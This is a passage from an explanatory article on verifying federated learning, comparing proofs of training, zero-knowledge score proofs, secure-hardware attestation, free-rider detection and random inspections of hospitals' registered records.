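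A full proof of training shows that the client trained on its data, which the proof in *PoCoFL* doesn't show. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines this as a proof that the client knows a dataset from which the stated algorithm produces the stated model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also requires the training batches to come from a committed dataset according to an agreed sampling rule. That requirement would stop a client from announcing its full dataset and then training on a tenth of it.

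Such proofs take a lot of computation because they have to cover every step of training. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that takes about 15 minutes to prove each step on VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, a client that takes 20 local steps would need about five hours per round for proofs.

Their own method proves only the finished model's score on the auditor's test, so the computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of training. The main operations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The method could help a server that can't test individual updates itself because it uses secure aggregation. But a good score is weak evidence of how much data a client used, so the method suits schemes that pay for results better than those that pay by the number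 of samples.

Secure hardware adds much less overhead. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) runs each training task inside a protected environment that signs a record of what it executed. The system's overhead is less than 9%, but every client needs suitable hardware and everyone has to trust its manufacturer.

Free-riders who resubmit an old model to avoid training are easier to catch. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) flags them by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the submitted models. A free-rider can evade this check by making a tiny change to the model, which gives it a different fingerprint.

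Clients may also want proof that the server followed its own rules. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) describes a way for the server to prove that it excluded outlying updates and averaged the rest correctly. Generating and checking the proofs takes minutes. The proofs hide which updates the server excluded so that attackers can't learn how close they came to the limit. But a rural hospital could lose all its influence because its patients are unusual, and the public proof would confirm only that the server applied the rule correctly.

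None of these methods can distinguish a real scan from an invented one. George and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't show that data are genuine or representative, and suggest that clients register their commitments when they join. That would make an ordinary inspection more effective, because a hospital couldn't replace its records after learning which ones the inspector wanted to see. If 10% of the registered records were fake, comparing 30 random ones with the hospital's patient files would have a 96% chance of finding at least one fake. Showing the inspector 30 patients' records would also sacrifice much less privacy than sharing them all. But if the hospital had registered only its common cases, the inspection would find nothing wrong because every record would be genuine. To detect the omission, the inspector would also need to know which patients the hospital had left out.
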